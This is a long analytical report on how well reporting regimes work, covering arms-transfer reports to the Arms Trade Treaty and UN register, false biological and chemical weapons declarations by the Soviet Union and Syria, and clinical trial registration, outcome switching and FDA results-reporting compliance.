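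At least five governments withheld details of arms they had sent to Ukraine. Belgium listed Sidewinder missiles but not how many, and the Netherlands did the same for F-16 fighters, air-defence systems and heavy machine guns. Australia and Denmark left some quantities blank. Poland omitted its donations altogether, but added a note saying so. The Belgian and Dutch reports still show what kinds of weapons went to Ukraine, while the Polish report shows only that donations were left out.

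Other gaps have no obvious security reason. Iceland has always reported the number of weapons it trades but never the countries involved. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports at all for 2015–2021, although researchers ranked it among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. It began reporting imports of major weapons for 2022 and of small arms for 2024. Stohl and Bramlett still count the United Kingdom among the 67 states with a complete record, because their measure, like the secretariat's, covers only whether a report arrived, not its contents.

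The share of private reports rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020 and has since settled at around 30%. Ten of the 22 states that reported privately for 2024, including China and Brazil, had never published a treaty report. Eight others had switched from public to private reporting. Fewer states have moved from private to public reporting, though Finland and Greece returned to public reports in 2025.

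Far fewer reports are useful than the headline rate suggests, because many are late, private or vague. The ATT Monitor, a project of Control Arms that checks each public report, calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if the government publishes it, breaks the figures down by type of weapon, names the trading partners, distinguishes authorised from actual transfers, and gives either quantities or values. In a briefing published by the United Nations as *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), the Monitor's researchers said that 26 states met this standard for 2024, or 23% of those that owed a report, the lowest share since the treaty took effect. Only a third of members had filed a report that was both public and on time. However, more governments than the year before gave figures by weapon type and separated authorised from actual transfers.

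### The forwarding box

In 2021 the treaty's members introduced a new report template with an extra box on its first page. Governments can tick it to let UNODA use the relevant information as the basis for their country's filing to the UN register (ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, *Annual Report on Exports and Imports of Conventional Arms*, 2021). The treaty secretariat then forwards the reports in batches. The box created a natural experiment, because it cut the effort of a second filing almost to zero for treaty members and changed nothing for other countries.

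Governments ticked the box in 31 of 80 reports for 2021 and in 41 reports for each of the three most recent years. The register's partial recovery began at the same time.

The number of governments that ticked the box exaggerates the effect of forwarding, because many of them would have filed anyway. Australia and Sweden ticked it for 2024, but they had also reported to the register for 2017. Better evidence comes from regions where few governments used to report. One African state filed to the register for 2017, and eight had done so for 2024 by October 2025. Five of the eight (Benin, Botswana, Lesotho, Madagascar and Sierra Leone) had ticked the box in their treaty reports. A UN group of government experts, which Stohl and Bramlett quote, also concluded that forwarding had affected the number of reports from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean.

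Other things also changed in those years. UNODA and UNIDIR ran online training workshops for government officials in 2023 and 2024, and offered them in French and Spanish as well as English in 2025. UNODA also published a step-by-step guide to filing and contacted governments directly. The workshops can't have prompted reports that arrived in 2022, but many of the reports on 2021 transfers came in after August 2022, and some may have arrived after the training began. The starting point may also have been unusually low, since governments compiled their reports on 2020 transfers during the pandemic.

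Register filings peaked at 79 for 2022, when 35 governments ticked the box, and fell to 72 for 2023, when 41 did. This is evidence against the box being the main cause, though it doesn't settle the matter. Most likely, the box brought in perhaps a dozen governments that already reported to the treaty, and training and reminders account for some of the rest. The box could not have brought in states outside the treaty.

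The secretariat's online reporting tool, an earlier attempt to make reporting easier, had much less effect than the box, which requires no new software or habits. Members used the tool for 13 of 71 reports for 2018 but only six for 2025. In a 2026 survey, which only 20 members had answered by March, officials attributed this to a lack of awareness or training and a preference for a document they could edit offline.

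Some states do not report to the register even when doing so takes no extra work. As of October 2025, 14 UN members had reported under the treaty but not to the register for 2024. Eleven had filed their treaty reports privately, so they probably stayed out of the register because they did not want the information published. The other three were Malta, Montenegro and Slovenia. Malta had ticked the box to share its treaty report with the register, and the report may have been waiting for the next batch.

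Some states keep their treaty reports private but publish their register filings. Albania, Brazil, China, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius, Paraguay, Senegal and Slovakia did this for 2024. Some of them filed directly with UNODA, while others ticked the box on their private treaty report that allows it to be used for the register.

Stohl and Bramlett wondered whether such governments wanted to hide their small-arms exports, which they must report under the treaty but not to the register. That could be true of China, which disclosed only exports of major weapons to the register. But eight of the ten published some small-arms data there, including exports in the case of Brazil and Slovakia, and Cyprus declared that it had no transfers. For most of the ten, the private setting may be an old choice that nobody has revisited, or a different office may have chosen it. Counting their register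 filings, 60 of the 72 treaty reporters have some public record for 2024, up from 50.

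## Biological and chemical weapons declarations

A false report filed by the deadline raises both the reporting rate and the on-time rate. Comparing exporters' and importers' entries can expose some false arms reports, but it can't expose a weapon that a country develops secretly at home, because there is no importer to report it. The Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, under which nobody checks them, while hiding weapons work that the treaty banned. Syria did the same under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections.

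### The biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to build trust by exchanging information every year in filings called confidence-building measures. They expanded these measures in 1991, in an annex to the Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992).

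Each government fills in a set of forms, which Shearer, Potter and colleagues describe in *BWC confidence building measures*. Form A covers high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, Form B unusual outbreaks of disease, Form C the publication of research, Form E national laws, Form F past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946, and Form G vaccine factories. A government with nothing to report can easily say so. Members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011 and have not changed the forms since, according to a United Nations briefing in August 2025.

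Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filings are due on 15 April, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. Governments sent 106 in 2023, the first year with more than 100, and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events (2025). By August 2025 they had sent 101 for that year. The treaty had 189 members in May 2025, by the UN count cited in Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention*, so the 2025 reporting rate was 53% about four months after the deadline. The 2024 rate was about 60%. These rates are close to the Arms Trade Treaty's, but the number of biological filings rose every year from 2018 to 2024, while the arms treaty's rate has been roughly flat.

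CBW Events suggests that some governments may not file because they are unsure what the exchange achieves. Outsiders also have trouble using the exchange because, according to the support unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page, each government decides whether the public can read its filing.

Shearer and colleagues note doubts about the completeness and accuracy of the filings, and nobody is responsible for resolving them. A vaccine factory has no counterparty that must file its own report. Even a visitor might struggle to tell what a laboratory is for because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out, any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and expertise that could serve a weapons programme.

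Members spent the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A working group is now trying again, with a mandate that includes "compliance and verification" and allows it to propose legally binding measures (UNIDIR, 2026). By late August it was on the seventh revision of its draft report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). It is due to meet again on 7 December.

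### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat's scientists secretly developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons.

The Soviet government took part in the yearly exchange from its start in 1987, but its filings did not disclose Biopreparat's weapons work. Until Form F was added in the 1991 expansion, no form required the government to state directly whether it had an offensive programme, so it could easily conceal one by describing its laboratories as civilian. It had also blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people, although the anthrax had escaped from a military plant.

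Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work to British intelligence. When American and British experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991, their hosts still denied that the research was for weapons.

In April 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin banned work on biological weapons in Russia. The newspaper Izvestiya ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", in the translation listed by CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. Yeltsin also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then used the new Form F to declare an offensive programme that had continued long after 1975.

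Russia's admission in Form F was incomplete. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, Russia agreed to clarify what it had put in the form, provide information on request about what it had dismantled, and invite independent scientists to help investigate compliance, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The three governments set up working groups to consider how to monitor the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks petered out within a few years without British or American experts getting into Russia's military biological laboratories.

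### Declarations that inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A new member must declare any chemical weapons it has and the places where it made and stored them, and submit a plan for destroying them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit the declared sites, compare the stocks with the inventory and watch the destruction. Members also declare certain industrial chemical plants, and inspectors visit some of them.

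The government that files a declaration remains responsible for it. Inspectors can question an entry or ask for samples, but they usually need the government's cooperation to look anywhere it has not listed. The treaty lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no member demanded one of Syria.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan to eliminate its arsenal, and Syria had to file much faster than the treaty normally requires. It submitted its declaration on 23 October, four days early, and the document apparently ran to 714 pages, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. Syria complied fully by the measures used for the arms registers.

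Syria's declaration covered 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025). Foreign governments helped remove the declared chemicals from Syria in 2014 and destroy them, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Al-Bab noted that some people on social media took this as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although the OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared.

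Inspectors had already begun to doubt the rest of Syria's chemical weapons declaration. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, whose experts interviewed Syrian officials, took samples and compared the results with what Syria had declared. Over the following decade President Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times, and the team raised 26 issues with it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Speakers Urge Breakthrough on Syria’s Chemical Weapons Compliance*. The team could never confirm that the declaration was accurate.

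Syria amended its declaration 20 times while inspectors kept finding new inconsistencies. This looks more like a government admitting only what it could no longer deny than one correcting honest mistakes, though Al-Bab allows that some of the omissions may have been unintentional. The OPCW also found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty.

The Syrian government could slow the inquiry by withholding cooperation. In late 2023 it held its 25th round of consultations with the assessment team, after a gap of more than two and a half years, according to a United Nations account of a Security Council briefing. They had reached the 27th round by May 2024, according to OPCW's *Progress in the elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme* (2024).

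Penalties also did little to make Syria comply. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, to identify where it had made and stored those used in three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve every open issue. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of its rights under the convention, but Assad's government had still not complied when it fell in December 2024.

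### What inspectors found after Assad

Four days after Syria's change of government, OPCW Director-General Arias told the Executive Council that everyone knew Syria "did not declare its full chemical weapons programme" (Arias, *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW*, 2024). The following July, he described "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)*, 2025).

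Syria's new government promised to cooperate, and inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. They had a list of 26 declared locations and information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). At the same rate, up to 20 of the hundred or so suspected locations would belong in the declaration. This is a crude estimate, because inspectors probably went to the most promising sites first and had not finished assessing them.

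The search was slow even though the Syrian government cooperated. Samples from deteriorating buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site already reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Syrian officials handed over 37 boxes of documents, three of which alone held more than 7,500 pages. Then security worsened, and in March 2026 the OPCW's staff left the country for several weeks.

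In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria filed its declaration, a team visiting undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arias said the discovery confirmed his staff's conclusion, held since 2014, that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead them, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

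Syria's new government amended the declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August inspectors found that the stocks they checked matched the new entries, and they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the United Nations' transcript of a September Security Council meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The OPCW had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014. The Executive Council had restored Syria's treaty rights in July, and Syrian authorities had 18 suspects in custody, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

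Russia, Assad's main ally, told the Security Council that the matter could have ended much earlier if the OPCW's staff had acted in good faith, and accused them of dragging it out for political reasons. The undeclared bombs and rockets make that hard to believe. They don't show that every suspicion was justified, though, and seven of the team's 26 issues had been settled before the latest discoveries.

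In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported "important progress" in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But 19 issues were still open in May, and many of the suspected locations had not yet been visited.

### What inspection added

Other governments learned from inspections that Syria's declaration was unreliable long before anyone found the missing weapons. From 2014 the OPCW could point to specific inconsistencies, and Syria had to respond to them. Members of the biological treaty had no comparable way to question the Soviet filings, so they depended on intelligence and on an insider who defected.

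Inspectors who knew that a declaration was false still did not know where to look. Syria's government controlled the sites, the documents and the witnesses, and it had strong reasons not to help. Inspectors made their biggest find after the next government had given them access to all three. Russia's admission also came from a new government. A registry cannot count on a change of government to correct false declarations, and in both countries the first corrected account still left questions unanswered.

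Both of these cases also came to light, so they can't show how often governments lie. Participation figures count an undetected false filing the same as an honest one, so they would be identical whether two or ten of the hundred or so biological filings in a given year hid a weapons programme. Dividing the known false declarations by the number of members would give at most a lower bound on the rate of false declarations.

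A US State Department report said that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive biological programme, and Russia replied that it strictly observes the treaty, according to RFE/RL. The report also accused Iran, North Korea and Syria of having biological weapons programmes. The department said it had covered only the countries for which it had the most evidence, so its list was not an estimate of how many treaty members were hiding something.

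## Trial registration and the accuracy of registry entries

A clinical trial usually produces two public documents, a registry entry and later a journal article. Anyone can compare the two without inspectors or site access. This is a weaker test than matching an importer's report with an exporter's, because the same people write both documents. But the registry entry is dated, so the comparison can show whether researchers changed their plans after seeing some data.

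### Why researchers register trials

Successful trials are more likely to be published in journals than failed ones. If a company tests a useless drug five times and publishes only the trial that went well, doctors will think the drug works. With a public list of all five trials, they could see that four results are missing. The medical researcher Simes proposed such registries in 1986 (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, 2020). Public demand for them grew much later, after concern about undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx, according to Zarin, Tse and Ide in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005).

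Researchers can also mislead readers within a single trial. Most trials measure many things, such as survival, pain and days in hospital, and the researchers are supposed to choose one or two of them in advance as the primary outcome. If a drug does nothing, each measure still has a 5% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance by luck. Researchers who take ten independent measures and pick the primary outcome after seeing the data could therefore report success in about 40% of trials of a worthless drug (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If they registered the primary outcome beforehand, readers can see that it changed.

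The National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000 as a result of a 1997 US law. An entry names the sponsor, the treatment being tested, and the trial's locations, start date and outcomes. For the primary outcome, the library asks for both a measure and a time, such as "death at 180 days after the start of treatment".

### The journal editors' rule

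The 1997 law covered only trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions that companies and researchers ran under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permit for investigational drugs, which left out much of medical research. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the start of enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

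Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the library that runs the registry, counted its records before and after that date. The total rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Their table covers trials that tested a treatment and excludes purely observational studies.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
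| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Federal agencies added few entries, probably because they had already registered most of their trials. Entries from universities and foundations, which depend on publication for their reputations, rose from a few hundred to almost 5,000. Company trials outside the FDA permit system, which the law did not cover, rose from 77 to 1,348. Registrations also peaked in the weeks around 13 September. The rule is therefore the most likely cause of most of the increase. However, the drug scandals were recent and Congress was considering a bill to widen the legal duty, so some companies may have registered trials in anticipation.

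The registry kept growing after the deadline, and by April 2007 it held over 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week, according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*. The rule doesn't account for all of this growth. Viergever (2015) analysed 186,523 trials registered worldwide from 2004 to 2013, found that registration grew differently across regions, and concluded that local measures were needed alongside global ones.

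The journal editors had no legal powers, but they controlled publication, which researchers wanted, and asked for a short online form in return. It is unclear how high the reporting rate rose because nobody knew how many trials were under way. Zarin and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own figures.

### Late registration

Researchers who don't register a trial prospectively, meaning by the day the first patient enrols, can still register it retrospectively. A late entry makes the trial's existence public, but it is poor evidence of what the researchers originally planned to measure.

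The most recent large study covers 10,500 papers on randomised trials published in 2018. Al-Durra and colleagues could check the dates of 7,218 trials and found that 3,013 (42%) were registered prospectively. That rate excludes the nearly three in ten papers that gave no valid registration number. If none of those trials were registered, the rate would drop to about 29%.

Researchers registered 811 of the 4,205 late trials within 21 days of the start, which US rules allow. Counting those trials as on time would raise the rate from 42% to 53%. Al-Durra and colleagues suspected that some other researchers register only once they have decided to publish. Of 723 trials registered within a year of the paper's submission, 616 (85%) were late. That share is high partly because a trial that lasts two years, for example, can't be registered both on time and within a year of submission, but it is also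 consistent with researchers treating registration as journal paperwork.

Smaller, newer samples show higher rates of prospective registration. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues found that 69 (53%) of 130 randomly selected randomised trials published in 2024 were prospectively registered, allowing up to 30 days' grace. In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, Nelson, Tse and colleagues reported that 77 of 100 trials published that year were. The rates differ mostly because Nelson and colleagues checked dates only for papers that gave a registration number. Excluding trials with no registration or no usable number raises the Cristea rate to 72%. The comparable figure for 2018, with three weeks' grace, was 53%. Timing has therefore probably improved, though about a quarter of registered trials were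 still late nearly twenty years after the rule took effect.

The editors' rule depends on journals rejecting trials that registered late, and *The BMJ*, itself a member of the committee, has tried to do so. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to the journal in 2019–2021 without proper prospective registration. Most had registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had not registered at all. By 2025, 155 (88%) had been published, one of them in *The BMJ* and 96 in journals that claimed to follow the committee's recommendations. Only 24 of the 155 papers disclosed that registration had not been prospective.

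Because *The BMJ*'s editors had flagged these trials, the sample isn't random and can't show how common late registration is, but it does show how small the penalty is. The researchers lost the chance to publish in one journal, and the typical paper came out 12 months after they had first submitted it. The committee has no way to check whether journals apply its rule. In April 2025, it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to apply the rule because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

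Asking researchers directly doesn't help much either. From 2021, *The BMJ*'s submission form included an optional question on whether the trial was prospectively registered. Of 72 respondents whose trials were registered late, 60 said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or thought that ethics approval counted as registration. Others had an obvious reason to give the answer the journal wanted.

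### Outcome switching

Outcome switching is reporting a different main measure from the one registered, without saying so. Researchers can drop the registered primary outcome, relabel it as secondary, promote another measure in its place or change when they measure it.

A hepatitis C trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 departed from its registry entry in several ways. The researchers had registered the share of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as one of two primary outcomes, but the paper reported it as a secondary outcome. The paper also left out a registered measure of how many patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. For another measure, registered as "up to 8 weeks", it gave results only for weeks two and four. These changes don't seem to have hidden a failure, since only one of 624 patients had stopped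 treatment because of side effects. But a company that registered survival as its primary outcome, found no benefit and wrote a paper about tumour size would create the same kind of mismatch, and someone who read only the paper would not notice it in either case.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a project at Oxford, tried to correct papers that misreported trial outcomes as they appeared. It assessed all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading journals listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline under which authors must report every outcome they specified in advance and declare any changes. The team compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) if there was one dated before the trial began, and otherwise with the registry entry. Declared changes counted as correct reporting. When the team found undeclared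 changes, it sent the journal a short letter listing the discrepancies, and it put its coding sheets online for anyone to dispute.

Across 67 trials, the published papers correctly reported 74 of 97 prespecified primary outcomes (76%) and 450 of 818 prespecified secondary outcomes (55%). They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a correction letter.

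| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% overstates how often a paper's main conclusion was in doubt, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter. A better guide is the 13 trials (19%) that left out at least one primary outcome altogether. A 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, found primary-outcome discrepancies in a higher share of trials, with a median of 31%. Eight of those studies also examined the direction of the switch, and in half of the trials it favoured a statistically significant result.

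The journals' replies are better evidence about enforcement than the error rates are. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter, writing that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also cited lack of space, although the papers in the study reported an average of more than five undeclared outcomes each, and suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* published none of the letters and wrote that errors in registration documents were more a matter for those who oversee the registries. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, but left the trials' authors to answer them and took no position of its own.

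*Annals* posted the letters online and then warned readers not to rely on the project's assessments. Its editors made one reasonable point, that registry entries can be vague or out of date and a protocol is a better record of what researchers intended. The Oxford team agreed and had used protocols wherever it could find them. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol. The journal had described one as available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. For another trial, the team found two registry entries and a protocol from the same period that each listed a different set of outcomes.

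Across the 58 trials, the letters led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in *The BMJ*. The journals had all the information they needed to act, but no one outside them could require them to.

Outcome switching is still common. In the Cristea sample, 24 of the 69 prospectively registered trials (35%) had a substantive discrepancy in the primary outcome. Only 37 of the sample's 130 trials (28%) were both registered prospectively and published with the registered primary outcome. Nelson and colleagues, who counted outcomes instead of trials, found that 25 of 135 published primary outcomes (19%) did not match the registry.

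### Registry results and published papers

US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post a summary of their results in the registry. A large share don't do so on time, but the results that are posted can be compared with published papers. *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications* (Hartung, Zarin and colleagues, 2014) compared a random tenth of the late-stage trials with posted results that had finished before 2009 with their matching papers. When the two sources disagreed about serious adverse events, the registry usually had the higher number. These events include deaths and hospital admissions during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them.

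Later studies had similar findings. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2022) examined 99 hay fever trials, all of which had reported both serious and other adverse events to the registry. Of the 45 trials with a published paper, only 21 reported these events completely in the paper, and 43 had at least one inconsistency between the paper and the registry. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2025), which covered trials that deliberately infect volunteers, found discrepancies between the registry and the papers in 39% of the records it could compare. Serious adverse events differed in only 9%, but five such events were in the registry and in none of the papers.

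Twenty of the 45 hay fever papers came out before the sponsors had posted their results, so some of the mismatched counts may have changed in between rather than been misreported. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020) compared the registry entries and papers for 94 large trials published in prominent journals, nearly all of them industry-funded. For each of patients' age, sex and rate of completing the trial, about a quarter of the trials that reported it in both the registry and the paper gave figures that conflicted or could not be compared.

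The registry most likely does better on harms because sponsors must fill in its fields for adverse events, while authors and editors choose what to include in a paper. In the hay fever study, all 17 trials that finished after 18 January 2017 had reported deaths from any cause to the registry. Registrants will often enter an unfavorable number in a required field even if they would never volunteer it in an article.

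### What registry staff can check

The library's staff review entries and can reject one that leaves a required field blank. According to Zarin and colleagues (2005), they also look for nonsensical or internally inconsistent entries, check links and contact details, and confirm that an ethics board has approved the trial.

Sponsors could evade the law's requirement to name the treatment because it did not specify how informative the name must be. Registry staff had to accept phrases such as "investigational drug". In May 2005, Merck used terms like that in 120 of its 132 entries. The editors' rule also asked for the treatment's name, and by October Merck had only one such entry among 184. GlaxoSmithKline's count fell less, from 53 of 104 entries to 48 of 232.

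Companies did not have to fill in the primary outcome field, and how often they did varied widely. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of the 224 trials it registered that summer, while Novartis did so for 8 of 239. Among 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies, 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, while 17% were as vague as "clinical response". Vague entries have since become rarer. Nelson and colleagues found the registered outcome impossible to interpret in only 3 of 135 cases from 2024, although their sample included universities as well as companies.

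Reviewers can fix an entry that is empty, vague or inconsistent with itself, because those problems are visible in the entry. They don't see patients' records or unregistered trials, and they can't tell whether researchers chose an outcome before or after looking at the data.

A false start date is also hard to spot in a single entry. Sponsors can edit their records at any time, but the registry keeps the old versions, which outsiders have used to find changes. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (2024) examined 147,377 past versions of the entries for 11,908 trials. In 235 of the trials (2%), the sponsor had registered late but later moved the start date, so registration appeared to come first. In 158 of these, the sponsor made the change after the trial was over. Some of the edits may have corrected honest mistakes. Wary of such edits, Blanco and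 colleagues took their enrolment dates from the researchers' manuscripts instead of the registry.

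## Reporting trial results under United States law

Journal editors can refuse to publish unregistered trials, but this doesn't affect researchers who register on time, get a disappointing result and never write it up. Congress tried to close this gap with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires those in charge of many trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day if they don't. By July 2026 it had fined nobody, and about three in ten trials that were probably required to post results had none in the registry.

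### Who owes results, and when

The duty applies to "applicable clinical trials", which test an FDA-regulated drug, vaccine or device in people and have some link to the United States. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a trial has such a link if it has a site in the country, runs under an FDA permit, or tests a product made in the US and exported for research. Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mostly test safety, are exempt, as are feasibility studies of devices. In *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said in December 2023 that the act covered under 15% of almost half a million registered trials.

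Each covered trial has a "responsible party", usually the sponsor or a lead researcher the sponsor has given the job to. That party must submit a summary of the results within a year of the primary completion date, when the researchers take their last measurement for the primary outcome. The summary includes the primary and secondary outcomes and the adverse events.

A trial without reported results after 12 months may still comply with the law. The responsible party can certify that it is seeking FDA approval for the product, request an extension for good cause, or request a waiver. Counting every such trial as a violation therefore overstates the number of violations.

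The original act left much unclear. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, settled the details in a regulation known as the Final Rule, which it published in 2016 and which took effect on 18 January 2017. The rule also extended the duty to post results to trials of products the FDA has not approved, if the trial ended on or after that date. This brought in many failed trials, because a drug that fails usually does not win approval.

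A court later expanded the set of trials whose results must be reported. The department had exempted trials that ended before the rule took effect if the product was unapproved at the time, even if the FDA approved it later. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York held in *Seife v. HHS*, a case brought by the journalist Charles Seife, that the act allowed no such exemption. Sponsors then had to report results for roughly a decade of older trials. The drug-development company Certara pointed out to its clients that a trial record compliant before the ruling could now be noncompliant, even if the sponsor had changed nothing.

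### Why the published rates don't form a series

Three studies of compliance with the act found that most covered trials missed the one-year deadline. Prayle and colleagues (2012) examined trials that ended in 2009, Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012, and DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined trials whose results came due under the Final Rule. The first two teams had to infer from incomplete registry entries which trials the act covered, whereas the rule gave the third team clearer criteria and a wider set of trials. A higher reporting rate in the 2020 study than in the 2012 study could therefore reflect either better compliance or a change in which trials were counted.

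More recent estimates have the same problem. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited estimates for trials that ended in the four years after the rule took effect. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) gave a figure for covered trials in the whole database. Most of the 2024 team work for Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group that wants stricter enforcement. The FDA published its own estimate in April 2026.

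| Published | Trials counted | Share with no results |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Covered trials that ended between January 2017 and January 2021 | More than 30% (almost 3,000 trials) |
| January 2024 | Covered trials in the database, no period given | 23% (over 4,000 trials) |
| April 2026 | Trials "highly likely" to be covered and past their deadline, no period given | 29.6% (number not given) |

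The improvement and later relapse that the table suggests are doubtful, because the percentages are based on different sets of trials. If almost 3,000 trials were more than 30% of the total in 2021, the total was under 10,000. If 4,000 trials were 23% in 2024, the total was about 17,000. The larger set may include older trials that had more time to report, or trials whose results were not yet due. Either would lower the percentage even if no sponsor complied better. The FDA's figure is based on a third set, whose size the agency has not disclosed.

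The non-reporting rate also understates how often results are late. In the 2021 estimates, about 60% of trials missed the deadline, twice the share that had no results. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to public posting was more than a year. Some of those studies probably weren't required to report or had a valid reason for delay, so the average doesn't measure violations, but it does show that results often come late even for approved drugs.

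Nobody outside the government can determine exactly how many trials must report results. In a February 2024 letter, the FDA (2024) explained that no software can reliably identify the covered trials, and that its staff still have to read confidential documents to check whether a particular trial is covered. Outsiders can get fairly close, though, because a registry entry gives the type of trial, its locations and its completion date. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from Oxford's Bennett Institute, uses the registry's data to list overdue trials by sponsor, along with the minimum fines the government could have imposed. The institute says it does so because the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly.

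### Who reports

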